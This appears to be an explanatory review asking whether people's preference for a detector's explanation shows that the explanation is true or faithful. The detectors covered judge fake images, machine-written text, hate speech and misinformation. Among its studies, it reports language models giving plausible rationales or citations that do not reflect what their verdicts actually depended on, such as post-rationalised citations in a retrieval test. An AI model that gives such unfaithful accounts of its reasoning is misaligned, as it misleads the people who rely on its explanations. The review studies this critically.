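# Whether human preference for a detection model's explanation shows that it is accurate or faithful

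## Detection models, their explanations and how people rate them

A detection model, or detector, is a machine-learning model that decides whether an input belongs to a flagged class, such as fake images, machine-written text or hate speech. Its decision on a single input is called the verdict. Moderators, fact-checkers and forensic analysts use detectors, and universities are interested in them because students can hand in machine-written essays. A verdict alone gives these people little to act on and the person accused little to answer. Many detectors therefore come with an explanation, which is whatever a person is shown as the reason for the verdict, such as highlighted words or regions, a rule, or a few sentences of text. Developers often support these explanations by showing that people rate them highly or prefer them to others.

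### What detectors do

*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides fake images into two classes. A fully synthetic image is made entirely by a generator, while a tampered image is a real photograph in which someone has replaced an object or a region. Developers usually train a detector on images labelled real or fake. Some differences between real and fake images are visible, such as a hand with six fingers, but many are not. For example, generators enlarge coarse internal images to full size, and this up-sampling leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that no viewer would notice. The labels also specify only the right answer, not how to reach it, so a detector can come to depend on accidental features of its training data, such as file format.

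Visible flaws in AI-generated images have become scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images that successive generators made from the same prompt between 2022 and 2025, and the later ones are clearly more realistic. General vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can also serve as detectors without special training. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), each model first received four labelled examples and then one portrait at a time. For each one, it returned "REAL" or "AI", a confidence from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence rationale.

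A common way to detect machine-written text is to take a language model such as RoBERTa and train it further as a classifier on labelled human and machine writing. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes both such classifiers and DetectGPT, which needs no labelled examples. DetectGPT relies on the fact that a language model's output tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability function, so small rewordings make it less probable, whereas rewording human text has no such consistent effect. It makes altered copies of a passage, computes the log-probability of the original and each copy under a language model, and flags the passage if the original scores clearly above the copies. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains watermarking, in which the generator embeds a signal in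 the text as it writes that a detector can recover but readers do not perceive.

Hate speech detectors classify what a text means rather than where it came from. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, adopt the United Nations definition, which covers communication that attacks or demeans people on the basis of religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor, but not ordinary insults. Early systems paired classical classifiers with word lists. Neural networks followed, and large language models now do much of the detection. The system in *Explain the Flag* uses both word lists and language models. One part matches words against a curated vocabulary, then uses a language model to classify whether each match is derogatory in context, since a single Greek word can mean "sister", "nun" or a slur for gay men. The other part gives a language model the text and a list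 of identity characteristics. The system flags a text if either part detects hate speech.

A misinformation detector takes a claim as input and judges whether it is true. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) divides earlier work on scientific fact-checking into evidence retrieval (finding documents that bear on the claim), rationale selection (picking out the relevant passages), claim verification (reaching a verdict) and explanation generation (writing up the grounds for it). A reader can compare such an explanation with the cited documents, just as they can compare an explanation of a hate speech verdict with the post itself. Verdicts about whether a machine produced an image or a text are harder to follow, because people may be unable to see the signal the verdict depends on.

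### Forms of explanation

Highlighted words usually represent importance scores, which are numbers for how much each word, or each region of an image, affected the verdict. Most work on text detectors uses one of two methods to compute them.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the detector as a black box that it can query at will. Given one document, it makes many copies with randomly chosen words missing and records the detector's output on each. It then fits a simple stand-in model, a weighted sum with one weight per word, that reproduces those outputs as well as possible. If f(z) is the detector's output on a copy z, g(z) the output of the weighted sum, and π(z) a number that shrinks as the copy departs from the original, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

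Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

and displays the words with the largest weights. For images it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of dropping words. The result describes the detector only in the neighbourhood of this one input. A word with a large weight here may have none in the next document.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the detector's output. Suppose a detector's score for "machine" is 0.5 with two words hidden, 0.6 with only the first showing, 0.7 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The first word adds 0.1 if it is revealed before the second and 0.2 if it is revealed after, so its share is the average, 0.15. The second word adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its share is 0.25. The shares sum to 0.4, the difference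 between 0.5 and 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of sharing satisfies that condition and two other natural ones. M words can be hidden or shown in 2^M combinations, so software approximates the shares.

LIME and SHAP look much alike on screen. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), LIME showed the ten most influential words and SHAP gave every word a score.

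An explanation can also be an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of features that almost guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. For a model that sorts film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" together might anchor the prediction "positive". If the other words are replaced with plausible alternatives, the prediction stays the same in at least a chosen share of cases, 95 per cent in their work. Among rules that meet this threshold, the method favours the one that applies most widely. Schoenegger and colleagues give an example for text detectors: if the document contains "delve", the detector will predict "machine" in 70 per cent of cases.

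Free text is the most flexible form of explanation. A heatmap marks a suspicious area of a photograph but does not show what is wrong there, as Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Their competition required two texts per image, a detailed one for technical users and a short one for everybody else. The wording of the prompt affects such texts. In *TextFake* (2026), the prompt tells the model to look for malformed characters, unnatural blending, implausible layout and incoherent content, then to answer "REAL" or "FAKE" and justify the answer in one sentence. Only the one-word label counts towards the model's accuracy. Because the prompt lists possible flaws, the model can give a plausible reason whatever the image contains.

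### Who writes an explanation

Two explanations can read almost identically and have quite different origins.

Some detectors write their own explanations. The system in *AIGI-Holmes* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels an image as fake, describes it, and lists anatomical errors or breaches of common sense. Even then, the verdict and the text can be only loosely linked. AIGI-Holmes reaches its verdict by combining the language model's prediction with that of a separate visual component trained on pixel patterns. The order of the output also matters. The *TextFake* prompt puts the label before the justification, so the written justification cannot have influenced the label, while a prompt in *Mirage* (2025) puts the reasoning first.

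LIME, SHAP and Anchor are methods for explaining a detector that has already been trained. They work from the detector's behaviour on altered inputs. Their output is sparse, since it marks a word as influential without explaining why that word should matter.

A second model may also write the explanation after learning the verdict, in which case its task is to justify a verdict that the detector reached. In *EviDet*, for example, Zhang and colleagues freeze the detector and pass its image features, its predicted class and a map of the regions it weighted to a language model, which writes the explanation. Other systems pass attention maps or textual clues to the second model.

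In a close variant, the second model is given the true answer instead of a detector's verdict. Another *Mirage* prompt labels the image as fake, supplies a taxonomy of flaws, and requests four or five sentences on why it is fake. *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) gives a language model the true label of a video and observation reports from several forensic models. For the dataset in *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) gave models the fake image, the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences. A model with that much help can describe the edit well, but it has no detector's verdict to explain.

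People also write reference explanations, which researchers use as the standard for scoring other explanations. The three fact-checking datasets in *REFLEX* (2025) pair claims from professional fact-checking platforms with explanations that people wrote. For XPlainVerse, twelve people wrote explanations for 2,000 manipulated images, viewing each one beside the original photograph. Often people and models both contribute to an explanation. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators who knew the true label ticked types of flaw, drew boxes around them and added short notes, which a language model then turned into prose. For part of the AIGI-Holmes training data, people suggested corrections to the model's own explanations, and another model made the changes. Annotators like these work from the image and the true label, without access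 to a detector's inner workings, so their explanations can serve as a standard for what is in the picture but not for what a particular detector relied on.

### How people rate explanations

A rater using a five-point scale scores one explanation at a time. If the same person gives one explanation a 5 and a competing explanation a 3, we can infer that they prefer the first. Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants to agree or disagree with three statements, including that they now better understood how the detector works. Liartis and colleagues used one scale for quality, which combined relevance, completeness and correctness, and another for fluency.

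Raters show their preference directly when they choose between two explanations. In *REVEAL* (2025), three annotators compared anonymised explanations of the same image from two systems, and a system won the image if at least two of them favoured it. Some studies allow ties, and *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025) offers four answer options. When raters pick the best of several explanations, the pick counts as a win over each of the others.

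When there are many systems to compare, researchers can turn the wins into Elo ratings, the method familiar from chess. Zhou and colleagues did this with choices on 100 images. Every system starts at 1000. Before systems A and B meet, the formula assigns A an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. Afterwards A's rating changes by 4 × (S − E), with S equal to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two newcomers E is 0.5, so the winner moves to 1002 and the loser to 998. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.76. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so an Elo table ranks the systems in the pool and is silent on whether any of them is good. A set of uniformly false explanations would still have a champion.

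The raters may be crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform, or they may be students or experts. Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 students with a computer science background, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Liartis and colleagues used 18 experts who belonged to or worked with organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Such experts' knowledge of the subject does not show them how the detector works internally.

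Researchers often compare ratings with other measures using correlation, which expresses, from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. Rank correlation uses the same scale but compares only the order of the numbers. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters give the same answers, and Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In a study by Kuckreja and colleagues, for instance, two experts made the same pairwise choice 90 per cent of the time. Coin-flipping would produce 50 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. High agreement means that raters share a standard, but that standard could still be wrong.

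### A street photograph and two explanations

One example is a picture, made by an image generator, of a sunny city street with parked cars, a few pedestrians and a blue road sign. The white shapes on the sign look like letters but spell nothing. A detector correctly labels the picture "fake".

Garbled lettering is a well-known sign that an image is AI-generated. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), a guide to visible flaws, has a section on text and logos. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) lists nonsensical text among the cues that earlier guides recommend. Newer generators make the mistake less often, but anyone can check an image for it.

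Suppose a rater sees two explanations of the verdict. The sign explanation is one line long: "The lettering on the road sign does not form words." The shadow explanation is longer and sounds more expert: "The shadows of the pedestrians and the parked cars fall in different directions, which implies several light sources and does not fit a real outdoor scene." The shadow explanation is inaccurate, because all the shadows in the picture fall the same way.

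Neither explanation establishes what the detector relied on. It may have relied on the sign, or on an up-sampling pattern spread across the whole image. If it relied on the pattern, it would have returned "fake" even with the sign painted over. If most raters choose one of the two explanations, what does their choice show about whether its statements are true of the photograph, and about whether it reports what the verdict depended on?

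## What it means for an explanation to be correct, faithful or plausible

For the street photograph, we can ask separately whether the verdict "fake" is right, whether the explanation's statements are true of the picture, whether the verdict depended on what the explanation names, and whether the explanation convinces its reader. A rater who picks one explanation over another directly answers only the last question.

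### Four properties

A verdict is correct if it matches the true class of the input. An explanation is factually correct if its statements are true of the input. Groundedness is one part of factual correctness, which requires each claim to refer to something present in the input. The shadow explanation is grounded because the picture contains shadows, but it is still false.

Later work commonly takes its definitions of plausibility and faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can directly observe a detector's reasoning process and compare it with the explanation, so in practice an explanation counts as faithful if it names what the verdict actually depended on.

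Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what a person would have written, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing in its training ties that output to the model's decision. They consider this dangerous where a decision carries legal weight. A judge might, for example, see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

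Two of their guidelines apply to preference ratings. The first is that researchers who evaluate faithfulness should not ask people to judge the quality of explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. The second is that researchers should not score explanations against human-written ones. A faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and a person's account of why a picture is fake doesn't help explain why a detector called it real. The first guideline is right about people who only read the explanation. It applies less to someone who can paint over the road sign and run the detector again, but that person's judgment would then rest on an experiment rather than a preference.

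An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they would make better decisions even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a third dimension alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

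Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that no method will be strictly faithful. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. If a verdict depends partly on the lettering of a road sign and partly on a pixel pattern, an explanation that mentions only the lettering is partly faithful.

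### The road sign in six versions

The table varies the verdict on the street picture, what the verdict depended on, and the explanation. The picture is always the same, with garbled lettering and consistent shadows. The last column is a guess about a typical rater.

| Verdict | What it depended on | Explanation | Factually correct | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake | the lettering on the sign | "The lettering on the road sign does not form words." | yes | yes | yes |
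| fake | an up-sampling pattern | "The lettering on the road sign does not form words." | yes | no | yes |
| fake | an up-sampling pattern | "The shadows fall in different directions." | no | no | yes |
| fake | a faulty measurement of the shadows | "The shadows fall in different directions." | no | yes | yes |
| fake | the file format | "The picture is a PNG file." | yes | yes | no |
| real | the shadows | "All the shadows fall the same way." | yes | yes | yes |

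When the detector relied on the up-sampling pattern, the sentence about the sign is true and convincing but unfaithful, because the detector did not use the sign. A rater cannot tell, because the picture, the verdict and the sentence would be the same if it had.

An explanation can also be faithful to the detector but false about the picture. For example, a detector might have a component that estimates where shadows point. If the component gets this wrong and the error leads to the verdict, an explanation that repeats the error describes the shadows incorrectly but shows how the detector reached its verdict. A developer looking for the bug would want that explanation.

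A wrong verdict can also come with true statements. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, the collection of paired explanations with four answer options, has many examples in its annotators' material of a model correctly pointing out an anomaly in a generated image, then deciding that the image is real because the rest looks fine.

The file format is an example of a spurious cue, a feature that coincides with one class in the training data but has no real connection to it. If all the fakes in training were PNG files and all the photographs were JPEGs, a detector could do well by format alone. The faithful explanation would cite the format, but it would look absurd, and most raters would prefer the explanation that cites the sign. Yet a user could learn only from the faithful explanation that the detector will fail on fakes saved as JPEGs.

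Some faithful explanations look reasonable but still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers built in two stages. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. But the selector can determine the class itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for the other, or commas for one and full stops for the other. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, its accuracy was 69 per cent for one two-stage model and 54 per cent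 for another. This does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but it means that a reader who considers only the meaning of the highlighted words may misunderstand how the model reached its decision.

### Correct and faithful citations

Misinformation detectors often cite documents to support a verdict, and the same distinction applies there, because a citation can be correct even if the model did not use the document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer. However, the output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it from training and then found a document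 that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

One experiment tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone conveys no fact, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when it was a random one, 57 per cent when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

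The higher figures are harder to interpret than the 12 per cent because a relevant document may actually support the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test also assumes that adding a document does not change the rest of the model's processing. Even so, the random documents alone received 116 citations that are hard to explain as genuine use.

Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it, so an incorrect citation cannot be faithful. That makes sense for citations, because citing a document implies that it supports the statement. It would be a bad rule for detectors, because it would count as unfaithful the explanation that accurately reports a faulty shadow measurement.

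### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Developers rely on plausibility a great deal. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review. Some researchers ask people for their judgement. More often they compute how far the explanation overlaps with features that people have marked, for example by dividing the image area that both marked by the area that either marked. ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence.)

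The paper examines six reasons for using plausibility in this way. Plausible explanations are supposed to make a system easier to understand, more transparent and more trustworthy. People also judge each other's explanations by plausibility, and a plausible explanation is supposed to indicate that the model has learned the features people use, or that its prediction is good.

Plausibility is sufficient for understanding but not necessary, since people can understand an explanation that they find implausible. For example, anyone can understand the explanation "The picture is a PNG file," even if they find it implausible.

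Raters compare the explanation with what they already know, so the model's inner workings can affect their rating only by changing the explanation. In the paper's terms, plausibility is conditionally independent of transparency given the explanation.

A plausible explanation raises a user's trust in a single decision. But every model makes some wrong decisions, and some of those come with plausible explanations, which the paper calls misleading explanations. A user who keeps running into them may lose trust in the whole system. Misleading explanations also make it harder for a person and a detector to do better together than either does alone, because the person has to overrule the detector when it is wrong, and a convincing explanation makes that less likely.

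The comparison with human explainers fails because people and models decide differently, so a human explanation is not a standard for judging what a model did. Teaching a model to use human-like features may improve the model, but it does not make an explanation method better at revealing what the model uses. The last reason, that plausible explanations go with good predictions, could hold in principle, but nothing in the way developers build explanation methods ensures that it does. The paper recommends deliberately designing methods so that explanations look convincing when the decision is right and unconvincing when it is wrong.

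This is a strong argument against inferring faithfulness from plausibility. It applies less to factual correctness, which the paper does not treat as a separate property. If a rater finds the explanation convincing because they looked at the road sign and saw that the letters spell nothing, they find it plausible because it is factually correct. Experiments are needed to establish whether raters do check the sign.

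### True statements that are no evidence

Suppose a detector calls a street picture real and gives as its reason "There are vehicles and pedestrians." The statement is true and grounded in the picture, but it gives no reason to think the picture is real. Detectors do produce such explanations. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) includes one that only describes a nicely laid table with cookies, fruit, bread and a bouquet of flowers.

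A true statement is evidence for "fake" to the extent that it holds more often of fake images than of real ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

P(statement holds | fake) / P(statement holds | real)

A ratio above 1 favours "fake", a ratio below 1 favours "real", and a ratio of 1 favours neither. If nonsense lettering appeared in 10 per cent of generated street scenes and 0.1 per cent of photographs, its ratio would be 100. For vehicles and pedestrians the ratio should be close to 1, since people both photograph streets and generate images of them. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* brings the ratio closer to 1 by using a language model to caption the real photographs and giving those captions to the image generators, so that the real and generated images show similar subjects.

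The explanation about vehicles makes one explicit statement, which is correct. But offering it as a reason implies that vehicles and pedestrians are a sign of a real photograph, which is false. The shadow explanation in the street example states its further claim ("which implies several light sources"), but most explanations leave theirs unstated, and a rater who checks only the explicit statements will miss it.

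A statement can still be faithful even if what it cites is no evidence that an image is real. If most of the photographs in a detector's training data showed busy streets and most of the fakes showed portraits, the detector might well have learned to call busy streets real. "There are vehicles and pedestrians" would then accurately describe the detector's reason, even though the reason is a bad one.

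### Reference texts and the two senses of "faithful"

Reference explanations can be true or false, and plausible or implausible, but they cannot be faithful or unfaithful to a detector because they do not report a detector's decision. The same applies when a model writes the explanation after being told the answer. For *ForenX* (2025), researchers told the vision-language model GPT-4V that an image was AI-generated and asked it to list the evidence, so its list is an argument for a conclusion it was given. *ForenX* also states that the reasons behind a forgery have no definitive answer and that humans cannot perceive some of the evidence.

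Two reference explanations of the same image can differ without either being false. For XPlainVerse, Narang and colleagues had five annotators independently explain the same ten manipulated images. Agreement was 0.5 on the altered object and 0.44 on the visual evidence. One picture can contain both a garbled sign and a malformed hand, so an explanation that mentions the hand can be correct even if the reference mentions the sign instead.

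Reference texts don't guarantee factual correctness either. Kuckreja and colleagues gave their annotators a checklist that happens to cover both explanations of the street picture. One item is whether all shadows point roughly the same way. Another is whether letters are legible, with a readable street sign as an example of a pass and gibberish letters as a failure. An annotator would tick the lettering but not the shadows. However, the language model that turns the ticks into prose is instructed to name at least four cues, one each for texture, lighting, geometry, and boundaries or depth. If the annotator ticked only the lettering, the model has to supply the rest itself.

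One of the resulting top-rated texts describes an edited picture of a man looking straight at the camera. It treats his direct gaze as a sign of manipulation because the scene suggests remorse. This idea probably came from the instruction given to the editing model, which annotators of edited images could see. The man does look at the camera, but people often do so in unedited photographs too.

Papers on image forensics often use "faithful" for explanations that are true to the image. Kuckreja and colleagues include faithfulness in this sense among the criteria in their user study, and Narang and colleagues measure "reasoning fidelity" by whether an explanation identifies the altered object and the visible evidence. In Jacovi and Goldberg's vocabulary, both are measures of factual correctness. Conversely, Wallat and colleagues point out that an influential list of twelve desirable properties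 of explanations uses "correctness" for what others call faithfulness, while some work on citations uses "answer faithfulness" for support by the cited document. The critique of plausibility uses "truthfulness" to mean faithfulness to the model. A claim that users found one system's explanations more faithful may therefore be about the picture rather than the model.

### When annotators judge explanations of machine-written text

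An explanation of an image often names something a reader can look for. Explanations of machine-written text more often name a style, and it is less clear what would make such an explanation accurate. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, studied this with six language models from 2024: two versions each of GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen2. They took 1,000 human texts from an existing dataset, wrote 1,000 prompts to match them in theme and style, and had every model answer every prompt. Each model then read texts, decided whether a person or a language model had written each one, and explained its decision. The requested format put the answer before the explanation.

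Three of the co-authors, undergraduates in computer science, marked explanations as accurate or inaccurate. They worked on 100 texts from each of seven sources, the six models and the human writers. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. (Fleiss' kappa extends the chance-corrected agreement of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.)

GPT-4o was the best detector on average. It classified 78 of the 100 human texts correctly, but the annotators judged 37 of those 78 explanations (47 per cent) inaccurate. It classified 64 machine-written texts correctly, with 13 inaccurate explanations. Ten of its 58 wrong verdicts had accurate explanations.

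So a model can give a bad explanation for a correct verdict or a good one for a wrong verdict, but the quality of the explanation is still related to whether the verdict is correct. Ji and colleagues give full counts for GPT-4o and the larger LLaMA and Qwen2 models. Across these models, annotators rejected 137 of 387 explanations of correct verdicts (35 per cent) and 172 of 213 explanations of wrong ones (81 per cent). Some of this difference may come from the instructions, because annotators had to judge whether the explanation correctly justifies the classification, which is hard to accept when the classification is wrong.

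The annotators also sorted the errors by type. Each column in the table covers one detector's inaccurate explanations for either its right or its wrong verdicts, and adds up to 100 per cent.

| Error type | GPT-4o, right | GPT-4o, wrong | LLaMA3.3-70B, right | LLaMA3.3-70B, wrong | Qwen2-72B, right | Qwen2-72B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous features | 32.7 | 13.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 33.7 |
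| Surface features | 12.4 | 30.7 | 25.7 | 10.1 | 23.7 | 20.1 |
| Logic and emotion | 43.2 | 23.8 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 25.4 | 9.9 |
| Vocabulary | 7.2 | 20.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 26.4 |
| Hallucinations | 2.2 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 2.3 | – | 5.1 | – | 3.6 | – |

An ambiguous feature is one that either a person or a machine might produce, such as technical terms in a passage on quantum entanglement. A typical surface feature is a grammatical mistake. The logic and emotion category includes claims such as that only a person could write about hope mixed with sadness. Hallucinations are features that the model cites but the text does not have. In incorrect reasoning, the model identifies a real feature but draws a muddled conclusion from it.

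The paper describes GPT-4o's hallucinations as frequent, but they make up 2.2 per cent of its inaccurate explanations of correct verdicts. If that share applies to the 37 rejected explanations of human texts, about one of them is a hallucination. In nearly all the others, the text had the feature that the explanation cited, and the annotators objected to what GPT-4o inferred from it about the author. Most of the 37 are therefore disputed claims about how people and language models write, rather than false descriptions of a text.

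Even the hallucinations are not always clear-cut. In one example, a detector's explanation cites the repeated mention of "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough" in a short passage. Ji and colleagues class this as invented repetition, although the passage contains "gravitational waves" twice and "breakthrough" once.

Annotators can check that a text has an impersonal tone, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether that tone is an accurate cue. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the tone occurs in machine-written texts relative to human ones. The annotation guidelines avoid the problem by setting a stricter standard. In their worked example, a detector attributes a passage to a language model because of its structured argument and impersonal tone. The guidelines mark this explanation "Inaccurate" because people can write that way too. Yet such structure is common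 in machine-written text, according to the same note. A cue that appeared in 60 per cent of machine texts and 30 per cent of human ones would double the odds of a machine author, even though plenty of people write that way. Under the guidelines, hardly any stylistic cue would be accurate, however consistently the three annotators applied that standard.

A better method would be to count how often each cue occurs in human and machine-written texts. Ji and colleagues had enough texts to do this for many of the cues, with 1,000 human texts and 6,000 machine-written ones on matching themes. The counts might confirm some of the annotators' objections. For instance, the annotators reject grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine author, partly on the grounds that human texts are more likely to contain them. If the counts showed this, such mistakes would be evidence of a human author.

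The strict standard also affects the paper's proposed remedy, which is to add a third answer, "Undecided". With this option, GPT-4o's score for explanations of its own texts and human ones rose from 67 to 72 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Across the detectors, explanation errors fell by 13.3 per cent. Part of the gain may come from weaker claims, because the guidelines accept as accurate an explanation that a neutral scientific passage could have been written by a human or an AI, which is much easier to get right than who wrote it.

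Training a model to classify texts better did not improve its explanations. Ji and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2 model further on 20,000 labelled texts, half written by humans and half by the smaller LLaMA model. Its classification score on LLaMA's texts rose by 0.19 per cent, but its explanation score fell by 3.20 per cent.

None of these marks shows whether the explanations were faithful, because the annotators compared them with the texts and with their own ideas about writing. To find out whether GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the tone or vocabulary it named, someone would have had to change them in the text and ask GPT-4o for a new verdict.

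## How correctness and faithfulness are measured without asking for a preference

To test whether preference tracks accuracy, a study must measure accuracy independently of what raters like. Scores from one to five for "grounding" or "faithfulness" are not independent in this way, because raters can give a convincing explanation high marks on any scale. The alternatives compare the explanation with the input, a reference explanation, or the detector's behaviour.

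### Checking claims against the input

The most direct way to test factual correctness is to split an explanation into separate claims, compare each one with the image or text, and report the share that are true. Suppose an explanation of the street picture includes two claims, that the sign is garbled and that the shadows conflict. A checker reads the sign and confirms that it is garbled, then draws lines along the shadows and finds that they are parallel, so the explanation scores one out of two.

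A program can check claims about features of a text that it can count, such as commas, sentences or repeated phrases. Counting can test the claim that a passage uses unusually many commas, but not the claim that it lacks emotional depth.

The share of true claims is easy to inflate. Adding "There are parked cars" and "The sky is blue" to the false claim about shadows raises it from zero to two thirds. The share also doesn't account for omissions, so an explanation consisting of one true remark about the sky scores 100% even if the sign is the only visible flaw. Checkers who know a picture is fake may also see flaws they would overlook in a photograph. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing in real photographs and withholding the labels. A person must still check every claim, though, and a large test set may contain tens of thousands.

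### Scoring against a reference explanation

Comparing an explanation with a reference takes less work, since a language model can compare two texts without anyone looking at the picture again. Narang and colleagues designed two scores of this kind for XPlainVerse, which contains a million real and manipulated images. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, processes the explanation and the reference separately and extracts two lists from each. One list contains diagnostic entities, the parts of the image used as evidence, such as the lettering on a sign, but not objects mentioned only in passing. The other contains evidence claims, the observations about those parts, such as that the letters form no words.

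The same model then compares the lists with the opposite text. Precision is the share of the explanation's items that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the explanation covers. EntityScore and EvidenceScore are both harmonic means of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either is low. An explanation that lists every conceivable flaw has low precision, and one that names only one obvious flaw out of many has low recall.

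Suppose the reference for the street picture is "The lettering on the road sign does not form words, and its strokes vary in thickness." It has one entity, the lettering, and two evidence claims. The explanation being tested is "The lettering on the road sign does not form words, and the shadows fall in different directions." It has two entities, the lettering and the shadows, with one claim about each.

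| | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 |
| Evidence claims | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Wording does not matter, but the observation does. "The sign looks pasted on" would earn credit for the entity and none for the evidence.

These scores are computed without the image, so they don't distinguish a false claim from a true one that is missing from the reference. An explanation that named only a real flaw that the reference omits would score zero on both measures, like the false explanation about shadows. The reference may also be wrong. For one XPlainVerse image, an editing model changed the number on a microphone from 14 to 99, and the reference explanation describes the digits as unnaturally sharp and flat. The model that wrote the explanation had access to which digits had changed, so the sharpness may be a visible flaw or a reason the model supplied after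 the fact.

Narang and colleagues used the same two scores to measure agreement between annotators, which was also low, at 0.50 for entities and 0.44 for evidence. The table lists these figures with several models' scores on detailed explanations. "Familiar" images come from generators that also supplied training images, and "new" images come from generators that did not. BERTScore measures text similarity, and detection F1 scores the verdicts out of 100.

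| Explanations from | Images | Detection F1 | BERTScore | EntityScore | EvidenceScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-14B, no extra training | familiar | 41.2 | 0.614 | 0.181 | 0.055 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no extra training | familiar | 75.3 | 0.630 | 0.313 | 0.170 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no extra training | new | 71.8 | 0.618 | 0.308 | 0.135 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on XPlainVerse | familiar | 94.1 | 0.702 | 0.464 | 0.371 |
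| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on XPlainVerse | new | 33.4 | 0.646 | 0.357 | 0.221 |
| Human annotators, against each other | ten images | – | – | 0.50 | 0.44 |

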